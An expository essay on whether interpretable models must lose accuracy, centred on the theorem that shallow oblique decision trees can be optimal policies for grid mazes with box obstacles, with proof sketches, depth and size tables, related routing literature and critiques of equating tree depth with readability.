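# When a simple interpretable model can match the most accurate one: mazes, noisy data and the limits of the results

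## What it means for interpretability to cost accuracy

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it can predict something about new cases, such as whether a borrower will default or which letter a scan shows. Some models are small enough that a person can read the whole thing and work out its answer by hand. Researchers call these models interpretable. Others, such as large neural networks, are called black boxes because nobody can follow the computation from input to answer. Many people believe that interpretable models predict less accurately, so choosing one means accepting more errors. This loss of accuracy is large in some problems and provably zero in others, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people measure different things.

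### Decision trees

The usual example of a readable model is the decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A lender's tree might begin with "Is income above 40,000?" If not, the lender refuses the loan. If so, the next question is "Is debt above 20,000?", and the lender refuses the loan if the answer is yes and grants it if the answer is no. Each applicant follows one path to an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the answer. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path, here two. Its size is the number of nodes or leaves in the whole tree, here two questions and three leaves. Size can grow much faster than depth, because a full tree of depth $D$ has $2^D$ leaves, which is eight at depth 3 and 1,024 at depth 10.

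An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, while an oblique tree may test a weighted sum of several, such as whether income minus twice the debt is above zero. On a chart of income against debt, the boundary for that test is a slanted line, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts. Oblique trees can therefore be shallower, but each test is harder to read.

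### The price as a gap

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on which models a learner may choose. Let $H$ be all the models under consideration and $H_I$ the interpretable class, meaning those that somebody has judged readable. Let $R(h)$ be the probability that model $h$ gives a wrong answer on a new case. The price is then

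$$\min_{h \in H_I} R(h) \;-\; \min_{h \in H} R(h).$$

The difference in accuracy cannot be negative, since every model in $H_I$ is also in $H$. The definition doesn't specify which models count as "readable", so someone has to decide that before applying it.

Nobody observes this quantity directly. An experimenter sees the error of two trained models, and each may fall short of the best model in its class, because the data were limited or because the search missed something better. So

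measured gap = price + shortfall of the readable model − shortfall of the unrestricted model.

Because of the last term, a simple model can be more accurate than a complex one. A learner choosing from a larger class of models can more easily fit accidents of the training data, and when data are scarce, the resulting shortfall can exceed the accuracy lost by requiring a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using data from the credit scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict who will default. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, 69.7%, and plain logistic regression 73.1%. A single tree with seven leaves got about 72%. Results varied by around two points between test splits, so these scores are best treated as a tie. A more accurate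 model than any of these could exist, so the tie does not prove that requiring a simple model loses no accuracy, but the black-box results give no reason to think the loss is large.

### Decisions made in sequence

A robot crossing a warehouse makes many decisions, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions lead from state to state, and rewards or costs. A policy gives an action for every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward or cost expected from then on, often with later rewards discounted. The price of interpretability also applies to MDPs, where it is the difference between the best expected total that any policy can achieve and the best that a readable policy can achieve.

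*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) studies mazes on a grid. In two dimensions, the state is a pair of coordinates $(x, y)$, the actions are up, down, left and right, and each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal. Consider a maze with no obstacles and the goal at $(0,0)$, where the agent is equally likely to start on any of the four squares next to the goal. The best policy reaches the goal in one step. Which decision trees can match it?

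An ordinary decision tree of depth 3 can represent this policy: go left if $x > 0$ and right if $x < 0$; if $x = 0$, go down if $y > 0$ and up otherwise.

An ordinary tree of depth 2 cannot give the shortest path from all four starting squares. The squares need four different actions and the tree has only four leaves, so the first test must split the squares two and two. A test on $x$ alone or $y$ alone can only split them one and three at best. At least one start therefore gets a wrong first move, which adds at least two steps. The following tree adds only two: if $x > 0$, go down when $y > 0$ and left otherwise; if $x \le 0$, go up when $y < 0$ and right otherwise. From the square above the goal, the agent goes right, down and left, taking three steps instead of one. The average over the four starts is 1.5 steps, half a step more than the optimum.

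With oblique questions, depth 2 is enough. "Is $x + y > 0$?" divides the four squares into two pairs, and "Is $x > y$?" separates the squares in each pair.

| Trees allowed | Lowest average cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, depth 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Oblique, depth 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, depth 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Either kind, depth 1 | infinite | infinite |

The last row holds because a tree with a single question can choose between only two actions, so from at least one starting point the agent never arrives. The two ordinary trees above are the same size, with three questions and four leaves each. A limit of three questions would add no steps, while a limit of two levels adds half a step.

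Adding obstacles makes the problem much harder, but the main theorem of Mansour and colleagues is that shallow oblique trees remain optimal even with obstacles. Outside mazes, the loss from using a simple tree usually has to be computed. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, searched for the best depth-3 tree in 13 small environments, scaling scores so that random actions get 0 and the unrestricted optimum gets 1. In eight environments, the tree scored close to 1. On a slippery 4×4 grid with holes, they proved that no depth-3 tree scores above .96, so the loss is .04. On a 12×12 version, the search reached its two-hour limit with a tree that scored .68. The loss there is at most about .32, and a longer search might lower that bound.

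### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman helped to create CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and the random forest. In the essay "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the advice to prefer simple explanations: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Forests were more accurate than single trees on all ten datasets in the essay's comparison. The forest's error was 3.4% against the CART tree's 12.4% on recognising printed letters, and 24.2% against 25.3% on predicting diabetes. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

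In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's argument mainly concerns tables of meaningful features, such as age or income. One example is a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes, and predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in American courts that takes more than 130 factors. Rudin also objected to a widely copied chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

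In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argued that the idea of a simple model in Breiman's 2001 essay was too narrow. It seems to have covered little beyond linear models and CART trees. CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so a poor CART tree is weak evidence of how accurate trees can be. Breiman's nine-point gap on letters is the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model, plus CART's shortfall, minus the forest's shortfall, as defined above. We can't separate these three amounts using the table.

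That criticism is right, but it doesn't show that an interpretable model loses little accuracy on letters, and Rudin doesn't say it does. The 2025 argument is about noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. In such problems, many models tend to be about equally good (researchers call them the Rashomon set), and some of them are likely to be simple. For problems like image recognition, where the input determines the answer, Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate. Breiman's own numbers fit this division fairly well. On diabetes, where even the forest was wrong on nearly a quarter of cases, the gap was only about one percentage point.

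Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), raised this objection in his reply to Breiman's essay. He reported that a readable scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called the result an exception, but Rudin considers such results the norm.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious. In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that it holds in general, but they also point out that Rudin's claim covers only "many problems", chiefly with tabular data. A general proof may be too much to expect because "interpretable" has no general definition. Proof can be easy for a fixed class of models and a fixed task, as with the depth-2 trees in the empty maze.

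### Existence, search and understanding

"There is no trade-off" can mean that an equally accurate simple model exists, that somebody can find it, or that a person can understand it once found. Even in very small problems, one of these can be true while another is false.

Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is on. A tree of depth 2 predicts the lamp perfectly by checking the first switch and then the second. Now add twenty switches that do nothing, and use a learner that starts the tree with whichever switch most improves its predictions. Neither real switch helps on its own, since the lamp is on half the time either way. In a limited sample, some of the dummy switches will look slightly useful by luck, so the learner will probably start with one of those and miss a tree that is both perfectly accurate and easy to read. Vos and Verwer included a task built on the same pattern.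 Their direct search found a depth-3 tree with a perfect score of 1.00. VIPER, an imitation learning method that trains a tree to copy the actions of a policy that already performs well, reached 0.34.

Suppose a lamp is controlled by ten switches and is lit when an odd number of them are on. A decision tree of depth 10 can predict the lamp perfectly, and anyone who knows the rule can write the tree out mechanically. It has 1,024 leaves because every path has to check every switch. A person could easily follow one path and still not know what the tree does. The sentence "an odd number are on" is clear, but it isn't a tree, so a class of shallow trees excludes it.

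The same questions remain open for real problems. Nobody has found a readable policy that plays Go or chess as well as the best neural networks, but as Mansour and colleagues note, we don't know from this whether one exists. Counting nodes also doesn't settle how easy a model is to understand. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) compares two trees that sort 50 iris flowers into two species. Both have a depth of 2, contain three questions and misclassify two flowers. The first question in one tree sorts most of the flowers correctly, while the first question in the other leaves a high error that only the later questions reduce, which makes that tree harder to explain.

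### A price belongs to a class

Every figure so far depended on which models counted as readable. If trees of any size count, matching the best policy is trivial, because a tree with enough questions to tell the states apart can copy any policy on a finite set of states. Vos and Verwer had a program build such a tree for a robot crossing a 5×5×5 grid. The exact copy of the optimal policy needed 68 questions, which they judged too complex for people to understand, but a tree with 7 questions did equally well. Trees limited to a single question nearly always lose some accuracy. On the two-switch lamp, the best of them is wrong half the time, a loss of 50 percentage points. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore describe the loss as a curve that shows the lowest achievable error at each level of complexity.

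*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) holds that readable models carry a fundamental "cost", because they can express fewer functions. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, instead call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". Yet they first show that a model restricted to human concepts and simple combinations of them can lose information about the answer. They recover it by adding a second, unrestricted part, called a residual, trained so that it cannot disturb the readable part.

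One test used small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 concepts. The version that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of an ordinary language model. Adding the residual closed most of the gap, and switching it off returned perplexity to roughly the level of the concepts-only model. The combined model, which belongs to a wider class, therefore loses little accuracy, but the part of it that a person can read still loses about as much as before.

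## Why mazes have a shallow tree that is also optimal

For any maze with box-shaped obstacles, an oblique tree of modest depth can be optimal. Mansour and colleagues proved this by showing how to build such a tree from a map of the maze. The depth required depends on the number of obstacles and the number of dimensions. Stretching the maze so that the same obstacles are larger and further apart does not increase it.

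### The theorem and its assumptions

A maze in $d$ dimensions has a state for every point with whole-number coordinates, so it has infinitely many states. In two dimensions, the states are the squares of an infinite grid. Mansour and colleagues suggest that the coordinates could also represent a patient's drug doses, with excessive doses as obstacles.

There are $k$ obstacles, and each is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A box consists of the points with $a_i < x_i < b_i$ in every coordinate $i$, where the limits $a_i$ and $b_i$ are whole numbers. Because the inequalities are strict, the agent can walk along the side of a box but can't enter it. (A box only one unit wide contains no states and blocks nothing, so we can delete such boxes from the map at the start.)

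The agent has $2d$ actions, one step forwards or backwards in each coordinate. As in the empty maze, every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the single goal. If the agent tries to step into an obstacle, it stays where it is and the attempt still costs 1. Nothing is random, so the cost of reaching the goal is the number of steps, and an optimal policy follows a shortest path from every state.

The theorem is that every maze of this kind has an optimal policy in the form of an oblique decision tree of depth

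$$O(\log k + 2^d).$$

The $O$ means "at most some fixed multiple of". In two or three dimensions, $2^d$ is 4 or 8, so the depth grows like $\log k$. Doubling the number of obstacles then adds at most a few questions, no matter how many obstacles there already are.

The agent doesn't learn anything here. Whoever builds the tree knows where the obstacles are, and has to rebuild it if they move.

### Choosing one optimal policy out of many

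A maze usually has many optimal policies, and some of them can't be written as a shallow tree. Suppose there are no obstacles, the goal is at $(0,0)$ and the agent starts somewhere up and to the right of it. Any mixture of left and down steps that ends at the goal is a shortest path. One optimal policy goes left when $x + y$ is even and down when it is odd, as long as both coordinates are positive. No finite tree can represent that policy, because neighbouring squares need different moves no matter how far they are from the goal. Another optimal policy goes left until $x = 0$ and then down, which a tree can represent with only a couple of questions. To prove the theorem, Mansour and colleagues had to show that every maze has an optimal policy that a shallow tree can represent.

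Mansour and colleagues start by extending every side of every obstacle into a line that crosses the whole maze, and they also draw lines through the goal. Their example is a two-dimensional maze with the goal at $(0,0)$ and two obstacles. The first obstacle spans $x = 3$ to $6$ and $y = -1$ to $1$. The second spans $x = 1$ to $3$ and $y = -6$ to $-3$. This gives four vertical lines, at $x = 0, 1, 3$ and $6$, and five horizontal lines, at $y = -6, -3, -1, 0$ and $1$. The lines cross at 20 points, which they call corners, although many are not corners of any obstacle.

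Each state also has a set of points called its surface. If the state sits on a line in some coordinate, that coordinate stays fixed across the surface. If it lies in the gap between two neighbouring lines, that coordinate can take any value in the gap, including the two lines at its ends. The state $(2,-2)$ lies between $x = 1$ and $x = 3$ and between $y = -3$ and $y = -1$, so its surface is a rectangle with four corners. The state $(7,0)$ is to the right of the last vertical line and sits on the line $y = 0$, so its surface is the half-line that runs right from $(6,0)$, which has one corner. In $d$ dimensions, a surface has at most $2^d$ corners.

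No point on the surface of a free state lies inside an obstacle. Each obstacle is a box with its sides on grid lines, and no grid line runs through the middle of a gap, so a box that covers part of a gap covers all of it. If a point on the surface were inside a box, the original state would be inside it too, which is impossible because that state is free. The agent can therefore go from any free state to any corner of its surface by correcting one coordinate at a time, without meeting an obstacle.

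### Why going through corners costs nothing extra

The main step of the proof is to show that, from any state, some shortest path goes first to a corner of that state's surface and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. Mansour and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of times a path arrives at a new line, but there is also a more direct argument.

Let the old path be any shortest path from a state $s$ to the goal. Let $c$ be the corner whose value in each coordinate is that of the first grid line the old path reaches in that coordinate, or of the line $s$ already sits on. The old path must reach a line in every coordinate because there are lines through the goal. The first line it reaches must be at one end of the gap that contains $s$, so $c$ belongs to the surface of $s$.

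Now build a new path in two parts:

1. Go straight from $s$ to $c$.
2. Repeat the steps of the old path in order, but in each coordinate leave out the steps that the old path took before it first reached $c$'s value.

The new path never enters an obstacle. Its first part stays inside the surface of $s$, which is free. At each moment of the second part, the new position matches the old one in every coordinate where the old path has reached its line. In the other coordinates, the old position is still inside its first gap, while the new position is at one end of that gap. The new position is therefore in the surface of the old position, so it is free too.

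The new path is also no longer than the old one. The omitted steps in coordinate $i$ moved the old path from $s_i$ to $c_i$, so there were at least $|s_i - c_i|$ of them. The first part of the new path replaces them with exactly $|s_i - c_i|$ steps.

In the example, one shortest path from $(2,-2)$ goes up, up, left, left. Its first step reaches the line $y = -1$ and its third reaches $x = 1$, so $c$ is $(1,-1)$. The new path goes left and up to $(1,-1)$, then repeats the second "up" and the second "left". Both paths take four steps.

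We still have to show how the agent gets from one corner to the next. Suppose a shortest path leaves a corner and its first step ends partway along a grid line. The surface of that point is the stretch of line between two neighbouring corners, so by the same argument some shortest path from there passes through one of them. Returning to the corner it just left would waste two steps, so the path continues to the other corner. Repeating this brings the agent to the goal.

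If $V(s)$ is the length of the shortest path from $s$ to the goal, and $d(s,c)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $c$ with nothing in the way, then

$$V(s) = \min_{c} \big[\, d(s,c) + V(c) \,\big],$$

where $c$ ranges over the corners of the surface of $s$. There are infinitely many states but only finitely many corners, so knowing $V$ at the corners is enough to find the best route from anywhere.

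### Building the tree

The first job is to solve the maze of corners. Two corners are neighbours if they are next to each other on a grid line with no obstacle between them, and each link between neighbours is weighted by its length. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network, starts at the goal and works outwards until it has computed $V$ for every corner. In the example, $(6,0)$ and $(3,0)$ are next to each other on the line $y = 0$ but are not neighbours, because the first obstacle lies between them. The shortest route from $(6,0)$ therefore goes up to $(6,1)$, left to $(0,1)$ and down to the goal, for a total of eight steps.

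The tree has two parts. The upper part finds the agent's region by binary search. It compares $x$ with a line near the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain $x$, and repeats until it finds the line or gap that contains $x$. It then does the same for each of the other coordinates. The agent has the same set of corners to choose from in every state that reaches the same endpoint of this search.

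The lower part picks the best corner. For the region around $(2,-2)$, the choices are:

| Corner | Steps from (2,−2) | Steps from corner to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,−1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (3,−1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1,−3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3,−3) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The agent heads for $(1,-1)$ and reaches the goal in four steps, as many as it would need without obstacles. From $(7,0)$ there is only one corner, so there is nothing to compare. The agent takes one step to $(6,0)$ and eight more from there, for a total of nine, compared with seven in an empty maze.

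An oblique tree can only test weighted sums of the coordinates, and distances contain absolute values such as $|x - 1|$, which are not weighted sums. Inside a region this problem goes away. The upper part of the tree has already established that $x$ is between 1 and 3, so $|x - 1|$ is just $x - 1$ and $|x - 3|$ is $3 - x$. The total through $(1,-1)$ becomes

$$(x - 1) + (-1 - y) + 2 = x - y,$$

and the total through $(3,-3)$ becomes $12 - x + y$. The first is no larger than the second when $x - y \le 6$, which is a question an oblique tree can ask. When two corners differ in only one coordinate, everything else cancels and an ordinary question is enough. The total through $(3,-1)$ is $6 - x - y$, for example, so comparing it with the total through $(1,-1)$ amounts to asking whether $x \le 3$.

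The answers are always the same in this small region, so we could delete the questions, but they matter in other mazes. For example, a square room might be 10 units on each side, with exits at two opposite corners, $(0,0)$ and $(10,10)$, and a goal outside that is equally far from both exits. The agent should use the first exit when $x + y < 10$ and the second when $x + y > 10$, so one oblique question is enough to choose the exit. An ordinary tree would need more and more leaves as the room gets larger.

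Each leaf of the tree holds a single action. The agent corrects its coordinates in a fixed order, so "head for $(1,-1)$" starts with "left" everywhere in the region. The agent needs the full sequence of questions only for its first decision. After that, it can repeat the same action until it reaches the next grid line, and finding the next leaf then takes only a constant amount of work.

### How deep the tree gets

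Each obstacle contributes two lines per coordinate and the goal contributes one, so there are at most $2k + 1$ lines in each coordinate. Binary search over them takes a number of questions proportional to $\log k$, and the tree does this once for each of the $d$ coordinates. It then compares up to $2^d$ corners. Each comparison eliminates one corner, so this takes at most $2^d - 1$ more questions.

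This adds up to $O(d \log k + 2^d)$, slightly more than the theorem's $O(\log k + 2^d)$. The paper's appendix also gives $O(d \log k)$ for the search. When $d$ is fixed, the extra factor of $d$ is a constant and the two bounds agree. If $d$ grows with $k$, the proof supports only the larger bound.

Counting the yes-or-no questions in this construction gives these upper limits on depth:

| Obstacles | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
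|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 1,083 |
| 100 | 21 | 34 | 1,113 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 43 | 1,143 |

In two dimensions, going from 10 obstacles to 1,000 adds 12 questions, but going from two dimensions to ten adds more than a thousand, nearly all of them for comparing corners. The theorem therefore shows that interpretability need not reduce performance for floor plans and simple three-dimensional spaces, but a tree that takes a thousand questions to reach one decision is hard to call interpretable. Even in two dimensions, the theorem limits only the tree's depth, so the whole tree may still be too large for a person to read.

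The time needed to build the tree grows in the same way. Mansour and colleagues describe their algorithm as efficient, and it takes time roughly proportional to the number of corners to solve the corner maze. With 10 obstacles, there can be up to 441 corners in two dimensions and about 17 trillion in ten dimensions.

They also point out that their tree is not necessarily the shallowest. For the worked example, the construction allows up to 11 questions on a path: four to place $x$, four to place $y$ and three to compare corners. In fact an ordinary tree of depth 4 is enough. It has nine leaves, one for each row of this table:

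| Position | Action |
|---|---|
| $y < 0$ and $x \le 0$ | up |
| $y < 0$ and $x$ is 1 or 2 | left |
| $y < -3$ and $x \ge 3$ | up |
| $-3 \le y < 0$ and $x \ge 3$ | left |
| $y > 0$ and $x > 0$ | left |
| $y > 0$ and $x \le 0$ | down |
| $y = 0$ and $x < 0$ | right |
| $y = 0$ and $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 | left |
| $y = 0$ and $x > 3$ | up |

From $(7,0)$, this tree sends the agent up to $(7,1)$, left to $(0,1)$ and down to the goal, which again takes nine steps. The tree never calculates a distance to a corner. A tree designed for one maze can therefore be much simpler than the general recipe, which has to work for every arrangement of obstacles.

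### Sparse starting points and failed steps

Mansour and colleagues extend the theorem in two directions. The first helps in high dimensions when the agent always starts from a state with at most $n$ nonzero coordinates. We can add a grid line at zero in every coordinate, since the sides of the obstacles will still be on grid lines. The starting state then lies in a gap in at most $n$ coordinates, so its surface has at most $2^n$ corners, and the bound on the depth becomes $O(\log k + 2^n)$. In ten dimensions with two nonzero coordinates, the agent chooses among at most four corners instead of up to 1,024. The same method works when every start differs in only a few coordinates from one of a small fixed set of points, because we can add grid lines through those points.

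The second extension allows actions to fail. Suppose every step has the same probability $\alpha$, below 1, of leaving the agent where it is. If the chosen action would take the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the expected cost satisfies

$$V(s) = 1 + \alpha V(s) + (1 - \alpha) V(s'),$$

which rearranges to

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{1 - \alpha} + V(s').$$

This is the equation for the original maze, except that each step adds $1/(1-\alpha)$ instead of 1. With a failure rate of 20%, a step takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the nine-step route from $(7,0)$ takes 11.25. The failures lengthen every route by the same factor, so the best policy and its tree stay the same.

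This is a very mild kind of noise. The proof replaces one shortest path with another that runs along the grid lines, often right beside an obstacle, and it relies on paths of equal length having equal cost. It no longer works if a step can carry the agent sideways, as on a slippery floor. A slip may set the agent back on one path and be harmless on another of the same length, so the two can have different expected costs. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise as an open problem.

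### Older work on the same grid

The theorem relies on much older geometry. Engineers who lay out wires on a circuit board also need short routes made of horizontal and vertical pieces. Maurice Hanan, one of the first to study the problem, drew a horizontal and a vertical line through every point that the wires had to connect. The resulting Hanan grid always contains a shortest network joining the points. In two dimensions, Mansour and colleagues use the Hanan grid for the goal and the corners of the obstacles.

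Researchers began adding obstacles to this kind of problem partly because of city traffic. Larson and Li wrote *Finding Minimum Rectilinear Distance Paths in the Presence of Barriers* after working on transport in Manhattan, where Central Park made the usual "Manhattan distance" a poor estimate of how far vehicles had to travel. They showed that one can push the pieces of a shortest path sideways, without making it longer, until it passes through corners of the barriers. This reduced the infinitely many possible paths to a finite network, which they searched with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm. Circuit designers later used similar reductions. Zheng, Lim and Iyengar (1996), in *Finding Obstacle-Avoiding Shortest Paths Using Implicit Connection Graphs*, bend an arbitrary path onto a grid made from the extended sides of the obstacles, and Ganley and Cohoon (1994), in *Optimal Rectilinear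 Steiner Tree Routing in the Presence of Obstacles*, do something similar for wires that join several points. The amount of computation in their method depends on the number of obstacles and connections, not on the area of the board. The depth of the maze tree does not depend on the size of the maze for a similar reason.

*Shortest Path Queries in Rectilinear Worlds*, by de Berg, van Kreveld and colleagues (1991), is the closest earlier work. Their problem has boxes in any number of dimensions, a fixed target and a traveller who may start anywhere, and they use the same grid. They show that any path between two grid points can slide onto the grid lines without getting longer. They also split the problem the same way, first finding a good point to head for and then following stored directions from point to point.

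Their goal, though, was to design a data structure that answers route queries quickly without using too much memory. Storing an answer for every cell of the grid can take on the order of $k^d$ entries, so they built a more compact structure and accepted slower lookups, which take time that grows like $(\log k)^{d-1}$. The tree of Mansour and colleagues, by contrast, needs fewer questions when $d$ is fixed and there are many obstacles, but it may have a separate branch for every cell.

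In two dimensions, an earlier result gives a simpler tree than the 2022 theorem, provided that the obstacles don't overlap. De Rezende, Lee and Wu (1989), in *Rectilinear Shortest Paths in the Presence of Rectangular Barriers*, divide the plane into a number of rectangles proportional to $k$. Binary search on $x$ and then on $y$ finds the rectangle that contains the agent. Only two points are then worth considering, both on the same side of the rectangle. They differ in one coordinate, so choosing between them takes one ordinary question. Written as a decision tree, this procedure has depth proportional to $\log k$ and no oblique questions. The room with two exits doesn't contradict this, because its walls have to overlap where they meet; if they only touched, the agent could walk between them.

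Mansour and colleagues don't cite this literature. Their own contribution is the decision tree, with a bound on its depth that covers overlapping obstacles and any number of dimensions, and the recognition that such a tree answers a question about interpretability. The theorem is easier to trust because other researchers had already shown, by several different arguments, its central step, that a shortest path can be moved onto the grid without making it longer.

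The older papers also show that these results depend heavily on how the maze measures a path. De Berg and colleagues allow a penalty for every turn, because a robot has to slow down to change direction. The best next move can then depend on the direction from which the agent arrived, so they make $d$ copies of each point, one for each axis along which the agent might arrive. A tree would likewise need the direction as an input, in addition to the agent's position. If the agent can move at any angle among flat-faced obstacles in three dimensions, finding a shortest path is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. De Berg and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only obstacles and paths whose edges are parallel to the axes.

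### Open problems

Mansour and colleagues ask whether the tree could be shallower, or whether there is a matching lower bound. A simple two-dimensional example shows that the $\log k$ term is necessary. The goal is at $(0,0)$, and $k$ posts, each blocking a single state, are arranged ten units apart in a square array up and to the right of it. Directly to the right of a post, the agent can't go left, so its only good move is down. Directly above the post, it can't go down, so its only good move is left. The tree must therefore separate these two states for every post. Each oblique question corresponds to one straight line, which can pass between the two states for at most $\sqrt{k}$ of the posts. The tree therefore needs at least $\sqrt{k}$ questions, so its depth is at least about half of $\log_2 k$. This argument doesn't address the $2^d$ term, which is what makes the trees so deep in high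 dimensions.

They also ask whether the result extends beyond mazes. They call their method "compressing" because it replaces an infinite set of states with a small set that some optimal policy always passes through. Using it on another problem would require finding a similar small set of states and a short series of questions whose answers determine which of those states the agent should head for.

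## Whether a shallow tree is a readable one

Mansour and colleagues measure a policy's complexity only by the depth of its tree, and they call decision trees the "gold standard" of interpretable models. They didn't ask anyone to read one of their trees. Their theorem limits a tree's size only through its depth, so a tree with a short path to every leaf can still have millions of leaves.

### How large the maze tree can get

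With $k$ obstacles, each coordinate has up to $2k+1$ grid lines. The agent is either on a line or in one of the $2k+2$ gaps between and beyond them. This gives up to $4k+3$ possibilities per coordinate and up to $(4k+3)^d$ regions in $d$ dimensions. The upper part of the tree has a separate endpoint for each region.

| Obstacles | Regions, 2 dimensions | Questions to find the region | Regions, 3 dimensions | Questions to find the region |
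|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,849 | 12 | 79,507 | 18 |
| 100 | 162,409 | 18 | about 65 million | 27 |
| 1,000 | about 16 million | 24 | about 64 billion | 36 |

In two dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles adds about two questions to the depth and makes the tree about four times as large.

The lower part of the tree, which chooses a corner, adds more leaves. Choosing among four corners takes three comparisons, and the tree branches at each one, so a region with four corners ends in eight leaves. With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, the whole tree can have as many as 524,000 leaves, which would fill more than 10,000 pages at 50 leaves to a page. In three dimensions, a region can have eight corners and 128 leaves, and the whole tree can have more than a billion.

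These are upper limits, and much of the tree is redundant. If the agent always corrects $x$ first, for example, the eight leaves of a four-cornered region contain only two actions, left and right. The worked example with two obstacles has 99 regions, yet a tree with nine leaves was also optimal. For larger mazes, the size of the smallest optimal tree could be anywhere in a wide range. The array of posts shows that some mazes with 100 obstacles need at least ten questions in the whole tree, but this minimum is far below the upper limit of half a million.

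### Arbitrary policies also fit in shallow trees

Suppose a warehouse floor is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, and each square is randomly assigned one of four moves for the robot to make there. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find the robot's $x$ coordinate, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and ten more find $y$. So a tree of depth 20, with up to a million leaves, can reproduce this random policy exactly, and the same is true of all $4^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible policies on this floor. If "interpretable" means "depth at most 20", then requiring an interpretable policy doesn't reduce performance on this floor, whatever the task.

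For 100 obstacles in two dimensions, the maze construction allows 21 questions, so on this floor it is no shallower than a lookup table. In ten dimensions with 1,000 possible values per coordinate, a lookup tree needs 100 questions, while the maze tree may need 1,113, of which 1,023 only compare corners. If depth measured interpretability, the lookup table would be the more interpretable of the two, although it has up to $10^{30}$ leaves.

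The same trick works for Go. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to tell which. If we ignore the rule against repeating positions, a perfect Go policy therefore fits in a tree of depth 722, but the tree would not be readable.

The theorem's bound depends on the obstacles, not on the number of states. On a floor of a billion by a billion squares, the lookup tree needs 60 questions and up to $10^{18}$ leaves, while the maze tree for 100 obstacles still needs at most 21 questions and about half a million leaves. On the theorem's infinite grid, a lookup table would be infinite, but the theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy has a finite description. For a fixed number of dimensions, the size of that description grows no faster than a fixed power of $k$. The theorem therefore shows that an optimal policy can be compressed,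 but that isn't enough to make it readable.

### What a reader learns from the tree

The tree shows what the agent will do but not why, because some of the numbers in its questions come from route lengths that a planner, here Dijkstra's algorithm, computed beforehand. In the worked example, the choice between the corners $(1,-1)$ and $(3,-3)$ depends on whether $x - y \le 6$. The 6 combines the corners' positions with their distances to the goal, 2 and 6 steps. A reader can answer the question in a few seconds, but can't work out from the tree why the routes have those lengths. If the planner had used a map with an obstacle missing, the 6 might have been different, and the tree would have looked just as sensible. When the agent is already at a corner, the tree gives only the action that the planner chose, with no comparison to inspect.

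Someone who knows how the tree was built can understand more of it. Every question compares either the agent's position with a grid line or the trips through two corners. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this property decomposability, meaning that every part of the model has an intuitive explanation. The whole policy can even be summed up as going to the corner that gives the shortest total route. But applying this rule takes a map and a shortest-path calculation, and the tree contains neither, so someone with the map may well understand the policy better than someone with the tree.

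### One decision or the whole model

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that Mansour and colleagues call their policy interpretable because it is a tree and not a neural network. They ask, "How can they ensure that such trees are interpretable?" They also cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than models with equations, among which they count oblique trees. The maze trees are oblique, although in two dimensions at most three questions on a path need a weighted sum.

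The objection is fair, since the maze paper assumes that its trees are readable and offers no evidence. But the objection should also take into account that the paper limits the depth of the tree. Whether that limit helps depends on what a person wants to do with the model.

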